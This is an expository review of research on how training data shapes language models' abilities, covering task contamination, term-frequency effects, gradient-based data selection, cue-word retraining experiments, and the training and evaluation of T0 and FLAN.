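Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for signs that models had been trained on the tasks used to test them. They tested twelve models, including five from the GPT-3 series, on 16 classification datasets. They compared each dataset's release date with the date when developers finished collecting the model's training data, since a model can't have read a dataset that did not yet exist. Their baseline was a rule that always gives the most common label, which would score 70 per cent on a set of reviews that is 70 per cent positive.

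The models beat this baseline much more often on datasets released before their training data was collected. Li and Flanigan then took only the newer datasets and excluded every case in which a model could produce examples of the task on request. This left 51 combinations of a model and a dataset, and the model significantly beat the baseline in only one of them, with or without demonstrations.

Newer datasets might simply be harder, so Li and Flanigan checked how well fine-tuned models did on each dataset. They found no relation between accuracy and release date. But a dataset can be easy to learn with fine-tuning and still be hard to do from a prompt. Several of the newer datasets cover specialized material, such as the validity of statements in wills or metaphors in headlines, so the models may have known less about the subjects. The open models also scored close to the baseline on the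 older datasets, which left little room for them to do worse on the newer ones.

A dataset's release date is also an imperfect guide to whether a model saw it in training. The later GPT-3 models did well on FOMC, a financial dataset released after their training data was collected. Its creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those inputs to update the models.

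More direct evidence comes from Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned versions of the LLaMA model with public fine-tuning data. Li and Flanigan found 8 examples of a film-review task in Alpaca's data, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples resembling RTE, a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna gained 10.6 points on RTE. However, Alpaca gained 24.2 points on the CREPE dataset, for which Li and Flanigan found no examples, so fine-tuning can evidently change a score this much for other reasons.

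In another test, the models had to write database queries. Some wrote queries that exactly matched those in the dataset, including table names that weren't in the prompt, so they must have seen the material in training. Models with more exact matches also scored higher when the prompt included the table names, with a correlation of 0.88. That doesn't prove that memorization raised the scores, because a stronger model might both memorize more and write better queries.

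These results are a good reason to distrust the label "zero-shot" for a model with unknown training data, but they don't show that prompting works only on tasks from the training data. Kossen and colleagues found that Llama 2 models could tell which of two people had written a private message, even though the messages had never been published.

### Frequent numbers and frequent facts

A model might do better on material that is common in its training data, even if it has never seen the exact problem. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this with arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They asked it questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" and counted how often the first number in each question appears in the Pile.

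For each task, they measured the gap between common and less common numbers:

```
gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%
```

The table gives some of the results. For the time conversions, the count is how often the number appears within a few words of the unit, such as "24" near "hours".

| Task | Demonstrations | Average accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
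| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Hours to minutes | 2 | 19.4 | 58.0 |
| Hours to minutes | 16 | 42.8 | 80.1 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5 | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

With two demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy on multiplications by 24 and by 23 differed by more than 20 points, although a person who can do one can usually do the other. Even the less common numbers in this experiment appear millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

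Two demonstrations raised the average accuracy on multiplication from 5.4 to 35.9 per cent, but most of the gain was on common numbers. We would expect this if the demonstrations showed the model which task to do and it then relied on associations from pre-training. But converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with 16 demonstrations the model did it perfectly for both common and uncommon numbers. It could therefore apply a rule generally if the rule was simple enough.

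Razeghi and colleagues argue that OpenAI's search for exact arithmetic problems could not rule out an effect of the training data. A model that has never seen "23 times 18" may still do worse on it than on "24 times 18" because 23 is less common than 24. But they do not claim that frequency causes better performance. Common numbers may be easier for other reasons. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are frequent in text and also easy to multiply.

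Both correlational and experimental evidence link models' factual knowledge to their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000.

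The number of documents that mention both names is a rough measure. Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27 per cent contained something relevant, and the rest didn't help. Still, this count predicted accuracy better than counting either name alone. Among questions with fewer than five documents that mentioned both names, the number of documents that mentioned only one no longer made a difference to accuracy.

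People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about obscure facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. To test the effect of the documents directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, chose TriviaQA questions with different numbers of relevant documents, and trained a second model on C4 without those documents. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions with few, so removing the documents changed little.

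The removed documents made up about 30 per cent of C4, so the second model also had less training overall, which Kandpal and colleagues say made it slightly worse in general. But a general decline would not explain why its accuracy fell most on the questions that had the most documents removed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repeated mentions help a model learn a fact well enough to answer a question about it.

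This may explain some of GPT-3's mistakes on fine details in Natural Questions. The researchers found the same trend for GPT-3, but had to estimate its document counts from a similar public dataset.

Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly with model size. If the trend for BLOOM continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The calculation changes only the number of parameters, so it is a poor forecast for today's models, which also train on far more text.

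A prompt can fill this kind of gap in a model's knowledge if it contains the missing information. When the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia paragraph into the prompt, the open GPT-Neo models correctly answered far more questions about rare facts, and did even better on them than on questions about common ones. The models could already find an answer in a text, but without the paragraph they lacked the fact they needed.

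### Selecting training examples by their gradients

Counting works for facts because a researcher knows which names to look for. It is harder to say which words in the training data would teach a model to judge film reviews. Han and Tsvetkov (2022), in *ORCA*, proposed a method for finding training examples that affect the model's weights in a similar way to examples of the task.

To train a model on an example, a program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that example. The program then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. If a pre-training example and a film-review task have similar gradients, training on the example should also improve the model's performance on the task.

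The method measures this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their size. In a toy model with two weights, the gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and have a similarity of 1. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0, so a small training step on one example would barely change the error on the other.

Han and Tsvetkov applied the method to BERT-Large, which learns by filling in missing words. For film reviews, the prompt was "It was", a blank and then the review, and the model chose between "good" and "bad" for the blank. For natural language inference, the blank stood between the two sentences, and the options were "yes", "no" and "maybe". The procedure was as follows:

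1. Compute the gradient for the whole task, using the test examples and their correct answers.
2. Compute a gradient for each pre-training example, which is a passage of 512 tokens with one missing word to predict.
3. Select the 100 pre-training examples whose gradients are most similar to the task's.
4. Train a copy of the original model on them and compute the task's gradient again from this copy. The new gradient reflects what the model still gets wrong, so the next 100 examples should add something that the first 100 did not.
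5. Repeat until there are 20 batches, then train the original model once on all 2,000 examples and measure the change in accuracy.

The table compares the result with those from two other ways of choosing the extra training data: selecting it at random, and selecting the pre-training examples whose BERT representations are closest to those of the task examples.

| Extra training data | Film reviews | Natural language inference |
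|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 43.7 |
| Random examples | 71.3 | 42.6 |
| Examples with similar representations | 76.6 | 45.2 |
| Examples with similar gradients | 84.3 | 46.1 |

Two thousand well-chosen examples raised accuracy on film reviews by nearly 11 points, although none came from a labelled set of reviews. Accuracy on natural language inference rose by only 2.4 points.

Most of the selected text came from BookCorpus, a collection of novels that makes up less than a quarter of BERT's training data. It supplied 64 per cent of the examples for film reviews and 99 per cent of those for natural language inference. BookCorpus's large share makes sense for film reviews, since novels express more emotion than Wikipedia does. For natural language inference, Han and Tsvetkov suggest the reason is that words such as "yes" and "maybe" are common in dialogue and rare in an encyclopedia.

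In more than half of the examples, the missing word was one of the answer words. One passage describes a woman in a cheap apartment who feels better when she thinks about how "bad" it could be. Predicting "bad" involves recognizing something unpleasant. But the passages selected for natural language inference include characters answering "yes" or "no" in ordinary conversation, and it is less clear that these teach a model to tell whether one sentence follows from another. They may mainly have made the model better at choosing between the answer words.

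In a further experiment, Han and Tsvetkov first tuned the prompt for film reviews with 100 labelled examples of each kind, leaving the network almost unchanged. This raised accuracy to 87.8 per cent, and training on the selected pre-training examples then added only 0.3 points. On natural language inference, this second step slightly lowered accuracy. A better prompt could evidently provide much of what BERT had gained from the extra training.

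The method has other limits. The researchers were able to search only 0.5 per cent of BERT's training data. They used the test answers to select examples and then measured the gain on the same test, which favours their method. Most importantly, they started from a finished model, so their results identify text that can improve BERT now, which may not be the text that originally gave it the ability. A passage that taught BERT a lot early in training might have no visible effect if the model saw it again. To find out what BERT would have been like without the selected examples, the researchers would have had to remove them and retrain BERT from scratch, which would have taken too much computation.

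### Text that teaches a model to use demonstrations

Researchers can use the same method to look for text that helps a model use the examples in a prompt. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) applied it to OPT-6.7B, a Meta model similar in design to GPT-3. They computed the task's gradient from prompts with four demonstrations for each possible answer, then searched 2.5 million passages of pre-training text, about 3 per cent of the total.

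Training on at most 2,000 selected passages improved few-shot accuracy more than training on random passages in four of six tasks. Accuracy with selected passages was 64.7 per cent for spam detection and 83.2 per cent for film reviews, compared with 46.6 and 75.9 per cent with random ones. The researchers tried several different numbers of passages and reported the best result for each task, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

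The selected passages did not generally help when the prompt contained no demonstrations. Zero-shot accuracy on film reviews stayed at 46.8 per cent. The passages seem to have improved OPT's ability to use demonstrations, because zero-shot accuracy should also have risen if they had taught it more about films or about praise and criticism.

What kind of text does this? Topic appears to matter little, because the selected passages were no more similar to the tasks than random ones were. They did contain more rare words. They were also passages in which earlier text was of less help in predicting the next word. To measure this, Han and colleagues compared a model's prediction error with a short context of about 128 tokens and a longer one of up to about 1,024:

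```
information gain = error with short context − error with long context
```

The gain was lower for the selected passages than for random ones. This is surprising because a model has to use distant text to make use of demonstrations. The researchers suggest that the selected passages contain distracting material, so the model has to learn which parts of a long context are relevant. A few-shot prompt poses a similar problem because it contains examples of several categories, and only some of the examples resemble the new item.

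This fits the finding that models can look up the meaning of an invented label in the prompt, a skill that doesn't depend on the subject of the text. It fits less well with the idea that demonstrations only direct a model to knowledge of a particular subject. But the link with rare words and difficult contexts is only a correlation, because Han and colleagues did not build new training data with these properties to test whether it improves a model.

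### Changing the training data

Changing the training data and retraining the model gives stronger evidence. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* to explain why the first words of a response can greatly affect how well a model solves math problems.

Researchers gave Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, a problem and the first two tokens of its response, and the model wrote the rest. The first token was a full stop followed by two line breaks, and the second was the word "Okay". On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the model's accuracy from 42 to 78 per cent. A version trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct solutions, scored 75 per cent. For another base model, Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72 to 87 per cent.

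The two tokens contain no mathematics and no instruction to reason. Wang and colleagues separate the probability of a response into two factors:

```
p(opening, rest | problem) = p(opening | problem) × p(rest | problem, opening)
```

Supplying the opening makes the first factor irrelevant and leaves the second unchanged. The base model could already continue well after "Okay", but it usually began differently. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65 but changed the model's predictions after those tokens very little. When the researchers gave the base model the trained model's openings, it was about as accurate as the trained model.

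Responses that began with "Okay" averaged about 6,700 tokens, against 4,800 for the others, which gave the model more tokens to work out an answer. But some other openings led to responses twice as long again and scored worse than using no fixed opening. "Okay" still scored better when the researchers cut off all responses at the same length.

In one test, inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of the model's response raised accuracy, but inserting it from the third paragraph onwards lowered it. By then, the model had apparently settled into another kind of response.

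The likely source was in the model's mid-training data, a smaller mixture of text used late in its training. This mixture included synthetic reasoning traces (worked solutions written by other models), 83 per cent of which began with "Okay". To test whether these traces gave the word its effect, Wang and colleagues took an earlier version of Olmo and repeated a shortened form of mid-training with edited data. In one edit, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. In another, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. They kept the order of the data and all other settings the same.

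| Mid-training data | Supplied opening | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | "Chicken" | 2.4 |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Chicken" | 37.2 |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" | 38.3 |
| The same, with "Okay," before questions | "Okay" | 0.2 |

Without the edit, when a response to a factorization problem began with "Chicken", the model immediately made up a different problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, it solved the original problem and checked its answer. It still used "chicken" in the ordinary sense in other contexts.

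"Okay" kept its effect after the first edit, although the word no longer occurred in the mid-training data. It had already improved accuracy before this stage, so the model must have learned part of the association earlier. But the edited model almost never began with "Okay" by itself, as the probability of the word after the full stop and line breaks had fallen from 0.15 to about one in two million. The model still had the ability, but someone who tested it only with ordinary prompts would never have seen "Okay" elicit it. After the second edit, "Okay" led the model to write a new question instead of solving the one it was given, which explains the accuracy of 0.2 per cent.

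The researchers made a similar edit to an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose", a children's game, throughout the mid-training data. Accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6 to 17 per cent, while accuracy with "Think step by step" rose from 12 to 15 per cent. After the edit, "duck duck goose" was at least as effective as "step by step", even though it describes no method of reasoning.

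This suggests a second explanation for why "Let's think step by step" greatly improved an earlier model's arithmetic when "Abrakadabra!" did nothing. The model may have responded to the meaning of the sentence, but the difference may also have arisen because worked solutions often follow "step by step" and hardly ever follow "Abrakadabra!". Both explanations can be true, since a model learns the meaning of any phrase from the text around it. But the "duck duck goose" experiment shows that a prompt can work without the ordinary meaning of its words. The scores in that experiment were low, and accuracy also rose for the familiar phrase, so not all of the improvement came from the new association.

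The edits show that training data can determine which words bring out a model's reasoning. They don't show where the ability to reason came from, because the worked solutions stayed in the data and only the words that introduced them changed. Ruis and colleagues (2025) linked models' mathematical reasoning to pre-training documents that demonstrate relevant solution methods. Their study estimated the documents' influence without removing them, so it is weaker evidence of cause than retraining without them would be.

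Such strong cues may also be limited to models trained on synthetic reasoning traces, which repeat the same openings many times. The researchers edited the data of only two models, Olmo-3-7B and SmolLM3-3B, and both had trained on such traces. None of the openings they tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

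## How T0 was trained on prompted tasks and what it could then do

GPT-2's developers had suggested that a language model learns tasks from examples scattered through its training text. Sanh, Webson and colleagues distinguish this implicit multitask learning, which may happen during pre-training, from explicit multitask learning, where a model trains on many labelled datasets at once. GPT-3 could often carry out a task from a description alone, and they used T0 to test whether explicit training could give a model a sixteenth of its size the same ability.

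Multitask training was already common, but it needs a format that suits every task. Some earlier projects had turned each task into a yes-or-no question. Models trained this way typically could not handle new wordings, or tasks that did not fit the format, such as writing a summary. Ordinary language is more flexible because it can describe almost any task. The researchers claimed only that prompts are a natural format for multitask training and that the method works in practice. They took no position on whether a model understands a prompt as an instruction.

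### Sorting datasets into tasks

To test a model on a new kind of task, researchers have to decide which tasks count as the same kind. Sanh, Webson and colleagues sorted 62 English datasets into 12 tasks, including summarization, sentiment, topic classification, paraphrase identification and three forms of question answering. They grouped the datasets mainly by format because they found it difficult to group them by the skill required. For example, datasets labeled as common sense, which other researchers treat as a single task, range from household repairs to science. The T0 team themselves found most of the school science questions in ARC hard to answer.

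They kept four of the 12 tasks out of the training data and used 11 datasets to test them.

| Held-out task | What the model has to do | Test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | ANLI (three rounds), CB, RTE |
| Coreference resolution | Work out what a pronoun or a blank refers to | WSC, Winogrande |
| Sentence completion | Choose the most plausible continuation | COPA, HellaSwag, StoryCloze |
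| Word sense disambiguation | Decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | WiC |

The T0 researchers held out natural language inference from training because most people can do it without being taught, which made it seem a fair test of generalization. They held out coreference resolution and word sense disambiguation for the same reason, and sentence completion because it may be too similar to natural language inference. They also did not train the main model on any dataset that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3.

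The boundaries between tasks are debatable. Paraphrase datasets stayed in the training data, although identifying paraphrases resembles the held-out task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers argued that paraphrases must each follow from the other, and that a manual review of ANLI and RTE found almost no such pairs. Earlier work had also found that training on a paraphrase dataset before RTE lowered the RTE score. The researchers acknowledged that some question-answering datasets may include questions about what a pronoun refers to, and that there were too many questions to check. A held-out task is therefore one whose dedicated datasets were excluded from training, though the model may have trained on related examples.

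### Writing the prompts

T0 came out of BigScience, a year-long open research project with 600 participants. Its organizers asked researchers to write prompt templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for the parts of a data example. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions contributed templates. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes the software these contributors used. It displays each template filled in with real examples so the writer can spot awkward results, and another contributor reviews the template before it joins the shared collection.

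The RTE dataset stores one of its examples like this:

```
premise:     No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet.
hypothesis:  Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq.
label:       1
```

The label 1 means that the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Two of the templates for RTE are:

```
Suppose {premise} Can we infer that "{hypothesis}"? Yes or no?

{premise}
Question: {hypothesis} True or False?
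```

A program fills the slots and translates the label into a suitable word, which gives two prompts with different target answers:

```
Input:   Suppose No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet.
         Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in
         Iraq."? Yes or no?
Target:  No

Input:   No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet.
         Question: Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq.
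         True or False?
Target:  False
```

The second template copies the wording OpenAI used for GPT-3. Both templates were used only to test T0, because RTE belongs to a task held out from training, but the templates for T0's training data worked the same way.

The main rule for contributors was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand the prompt. The organizers asked for at least five to ten varied prompts per dataset and encouraged contributors to list the possible answers in some of them, because early experiments had gone worse without one. The target had to contain only the answer, so a phrase such as "The answer is" belonged in the input. The organizers removed prompts that required counting or index numbers. When a dataset recorded an answer as a position in a passage, for example, the model had to copy out the words instead.

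Within these rules, the contributors wrote very different prompts. In one template for paraphrases, the speaker runs Quora and wants to know whether to merge two questions. A template for summaries ends with "TL;DR:", the cue OpenAI had tried on GPT-2. Another template, for a different task, puts a question under the heading "FINAL EXAM". Some templates reverse the original task, so the model has to write a review to match a star rating or an article to match its summary. The researchers trained T0 on these reversed tasks but left them out of its tests.

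The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), contained 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when the T0 paper described it. T0 was trained on 39 of these datasets, with about eight prompts for each.

### Training the model

T0 started from T5, a pre-trained model with 11 billion parameters. T5 has an encoder, which reads the whole input and can use the text on both sides of each word, and a decoder, which then writes the output one token at a time. GPT-3 has only a decoder, which reads from left to right.

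T5 was pre-trained on a trillion tokens of web text to fill in short missing stretches. Producing only these fragments is quite different from answering a prompt in ordinary text, so other researchers had trained T5 on a further 100 billion tokens to continue passages. The T0 team started from this version, T5+LM, and also used it as their baseline.

They then mixed and shuffled the prompted examples from all 39 datasets and fine-tuned the model to produce the target answer for each input. The largest datasets had about a hundred times as many examples as the smallest. To limit their influence, the researchers sampled any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as if it had 500,000 divided by its number of templates. A dataset with two million examples and ten templates, for instance, would count as 50,000.

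A single T0 training run took 27 hours on 512 processor cores. T5's original pre-training took 528 hours on twice as many cores, so the extra training used about a fortieth of the processor time.

The researchers also trained two versions on more data, as well as a 3-billion-parameter version of T0.

| Model | Training datasets | Data added to T0's | Still held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 39 | None | All four tasks |
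| T0+ | 49 | Datasets used to test GPT-3, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag | All except sentence completion |
| T0++ | 55 | The above, plus most of SuperGLUE, including COPA, WSC and WiC | Natural language inference |

Some scores for the versions of T0 trained on more datasets are not zero-shot results. T0+ scored 85.8 per cent on HellaSwag, against 33.7 for T0, but it had trained on HellaSwag examples.

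For tests with a fixed set of options, the T0 team took the most probable option as the answer, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, but did not correct for the options' length. For each dataset, they tested T0 with every suitable prompt and reported the median score. They did not use the held-out tasks to choose prompts or decide which saved version of the model to keep.

### Results on the held-out tasks

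The table compares T0 with GPT-3 and with T5+LM, which is the same model as T0 without the multitask training. The T0 and T5+LM scores are medians over many prompts. The GPT-3 scores are the zero-shot results that Brown and colleagues published.

| Dataset | Guessing | T5+LM | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 33 | 32.9 | 44.7 | 34.6 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33 | 32.9 | 39.4 | 35.4 |
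| ANLI, round 3 | 33 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 34.5 |
| CB | 33 | 33.9 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| RTE | 50 | 51.8 | 81.2 | 63.5 |
| WSC | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 65.4 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 70.2 |
| COPA | 50 | 55.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| StoryCloze | 50 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 83.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.7 | 33.7 | 78.9 |
| WiC | 50 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 0.0 |

T0 beat T5+LM on all 11 datasets. The two models have the same design and pre-training, and the researchers tested them with the same prompts, so the multitask training must have caused the improvement. The gains ranged from about 6 points on HellaSwag to 46 on StoryCloze. T5+LM scored close to chance on most of the tests, but it may have had skills that the prompts did not bring out, so the gains do not show whether the extra training added knowledge or made existing knowledge easier to use.

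T0 was still weaker than models fine-tuned for a single task. An 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 92.5 per cent when fine-tuned on RTE, compared with T0's 81.2, and 93.6 when fine-tuned on CB, compared with T0's 78.6.

To test T0 more widely, the researchers used 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tasks from many contributors, with one prompt per task. They compared three versions of T0 with Google language models up to about six times its size. On 13 of the 14 tasks, at least one T0 version beat every Google model. This way of counting favors T0 because it gives T0 three attempts at each task. The table shows the scores on six of the tasks.

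| BIG-bench task | T5+LM | T0 | T0+ | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing code | 18.3 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| Combining concepts | 25.0 | 62.5 | 81.3 | 75.0 |
| Deducing the order of objects | 31.0 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| Checking claims against evidence | 38.3 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Syllogisms | 50.0 | 51.8 | 50.5 | 50.3 |
| StrategyQA | 52.3 | 52.7 | 54.0 | 54.4 |

The gains varied widely between tasks. On the syllogisms, where the model judges whether an argument is valid, all four models scored close to chance. StrategyQA was the only task where the Google models stayed ahead. Training on more datasets usually helped, but it lowered the score for deducing the order of objects by more than 11 points.

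A model can also learn to answer prompts without becoming reliable about facts. When the researchers asked T0++ whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism, it answered "yes" to both.

### Is the comparison with GPT-3 fair?

Sanh, Webson and colleagues report that T0 matched or exceeded GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets, despite being about 16 times smaller. On two of those nine, GPT-3 is in fact slightly ahead, by 0.2 points on COPA and 1.0 on WSC. On WiC, also among the nine, GPT-3 scored zero, probably because of a formatting failure, which exaggerates T0's lead. T0 is only about 2 points ahead of GPT-3's best WiC score with demonstrations, 55.3 per cent.

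That leaves six clear wins, five of them in natural language inference, one of GPT-3's weakest areas. The count depends on the choice of datasets. For instance, the researchers left out LAMBADA, partly because of the suspected contamination, and T0 did much worse on it than even the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

T0's advantage in natural language inference is large, however, and mostly remains when GPT-3 is given demonstrations. GPT-3 still scored below T0 on RTE, at 72.9 per cent, and on all three rounds of ANLI. On CB, demonstrations raised GPT-3's score to 82.1 per cent, slightly above T0's, but the CB test set has only 56 examples, so two answers can change the score by more than 3 points.

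The choice of prompts probably favoured GPT-3 in the comparison with T0. OpenAI published one score per dataset, which the T0 team suspected came from the best of several prompts, whereas T0's score is the median across its prompts. When the team ran GPT-3 on RTE with the ten prompts they had used for T0, its median accuracy was 53.0 per cent, little better than guessing. OpenAI's own prompt gave 58.8 per cent in this test, below the published 63.5, so some other difference in the set-up may also have lowered the scores.

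T0 had advantages over GPT-3 in design and training data. Its encoder processes text in both directions, which may help with comparing two sentences. T5 was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens before the multitask training, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. Most importantly, T0 was trained on 39 labelled datasets, and GPT-3 had no such training. The results therefore show that a small model with this training can follow some kinds of instructions better than a large model without it, but not that an 11-billion-parameter model contains more knowledge than one with 175 billion.

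### The two datasets where T0 fell behind

GPT-3 beat T0 by about 10 points on Winogrande and 45 on HellaSwag. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google had found a similar problem with FLAN, a model they trained in much the same way as T0 and at about the same time. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), they suggest that instructions are largely redundant when the task is to finish a sentence or paragraph, because a language model does this anyway.

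One such task, HellaSwag, gives the start of a description, such as one of a man clearing snow off his car, and four possible endings. OpenAI had measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each ending as a continuation of the text. The templates for T0 added questions such as "How does this sentence end?", and many listed the four endings as options, which made the task a multiple-choice question.

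The T0 team tested the explanation by removing the instructions. T0's median accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.7 to 57.9 per cent, about the same as FLAN's. The weights had not changed, so T0 could already choose better endings, but the instructions had kept it from doing so. It is unusual for a prompt to fail because it explains too much. The first result alone would have suggested that T0 could barely do the task.

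This explanation does not account for all of the results. Even without instructions, T0 was 21 points behind GPT-3 on HellaSwag. On Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two names fits a blank, removing the instructions raised T0's score only from 60.5 to 62.2 per cent. Instructions evidently don't harm every completion task, since T0 scored 94.7 per cent with them on StoryCloze, which, like HellaSwag, asks for the right ending. The remaining gaps may reflect GPT-3's much greater size or its longer training in predicting how a text continues.

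### FLAN, a larger model with similar training

FLAN started from a decoder-only model with 137 billion parameters, pre-trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Like the T0 team, Wei and colleagues used 62 datasets in 12 groups. They wrote ten templates for each dataset themselves, including up to three that reversed the task, and used at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset. Their classification prompts ended with a list of the possible answers.

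T0 is a single model tested on four held-out tasks, whereas Wei and colleagues trained a separate FLAN model for each group of tasks they wanted to test, using data from the other groups. They were also stricter about related tasks. When they tested natural language inference, they removed the paraphrase datasets from the training data, while the T0 team kept those datasets.

The next table compares FLAN with its base model and with T0. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates, and T0's are medians.

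| Dataset | FLAN's base model | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 44.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 39.9 | 43.9 | 39.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 42.4 |
| CB | 42.9 | 64.1 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 73.3 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| COPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | 33.7 |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | 60.5 |

T0 did about as well as FLAN overall, with less than a tenth of the parameters. Its largest lead, on CB, is partly due to comparing medians, since T0's mean score there was 70.1 per cent. FLAN's strictness about paraphrases doesn't seem to have hurt its results much, because FLAN beat T0 on all three rounds of ANLI.

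FLAN beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets. Wei and colleagues based that count on the template that did best on a set of labelled examples, so it is a less strict test than T0's medians. FLAN's training made little difference on HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA, which is consistent with instructions adding little to completion tasks.

The gains were much larger in translation and factual questions, where training on other tasks raised scores about as much as demonstrations did. When translating French into English, FLAN's base model scored 7.2 BLEU without demonstrations and 34.7 with five, while FLAN scored 35.5 without any. On one version of TriviaQA, the base model answered 18.4 per cent of questions correctly without demonstrations and 55.1 per cent with ten, while FLAN answered 55.0 per cent correctly without any.

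Wei and colleagues also checked whether the instructions mattered, since the benefit might have come from training on many datasets. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and another with only the name of the task and dataset before each input. Over four held-out groups, FLAN averaged 55.2, the version trained without instructions averaged 37.3, and the version trained with names averaged about 47. The gap between FLAN and the version trained without instructions somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because that version was first given instructions in the test. The version trained with names did not have this disadvantage when it was also tested with names, and it still scored 8 points below FLAN.

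### A conflict over small models

When Wei and colleagues repeated the training on models of five sizes, those with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters improved on held-out tasks, but those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity, while larger models had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

T0 contradicts this, because it has only 11 billion parameters and improved on every held-out dataset. Even the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, trained on the same 39 datasets, beat the 11-billion-parameter T5+LM by wide margins on some tests. It scored 64.1 per cent to T5+LM's 51.8 on RTE, 74.9 to 55.0 on COPA, and 85.1 to 48.9 on StoryCloze. So a lack of capacity can't fully explain FLAN's results.

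The conflict is smaller than it looks, however. On six of the 11 datasets (Winogrande, HellaSwag, WiC and the three rounds of ANLI), the smaller T0 still scored close to chance. The two teams also measured improvement from different starting points. The T0 team tested T5+LM with the same instructions as T0, and it did so badly that extra training could hardly lower its scores. Wei and colleagues generally tested their base model with GPT-3's prompts, which suit a model that has not learned to follow instructions, so it showed more of its ability before the extra training. Their average for small models also included factual questions answered from memory, a task T0 was trained on.

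One of two explanations Sanh, Webson and colleagues offer is that T5 had learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to continue it, and earlier research had found gap-filling to be better preparation for fine-tuning. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of pre-training directly. They trained three network designs on the same 168 billion tokens, once with gap-filling and once with text continuation. The decoder-only models had about 5 billion parameters. The encoder-decoder models had 11 billion but needed about as much computation, because each token passes through only one of their two halves.

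Straight after pre-training, the best model at zero-shot tasks was a left-to-right decoder trained to continue text, like GPT-3. But after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on T0's datasets and prompts, the best were those that had been pre-trained to fill gaps in text and could read their input in both directions.

This result helps explain why T0 did so well for its size. It doesn't fully explain why FLAN's small models got worse, because a base model that benefits less from multitask training should still benefit somewhat.

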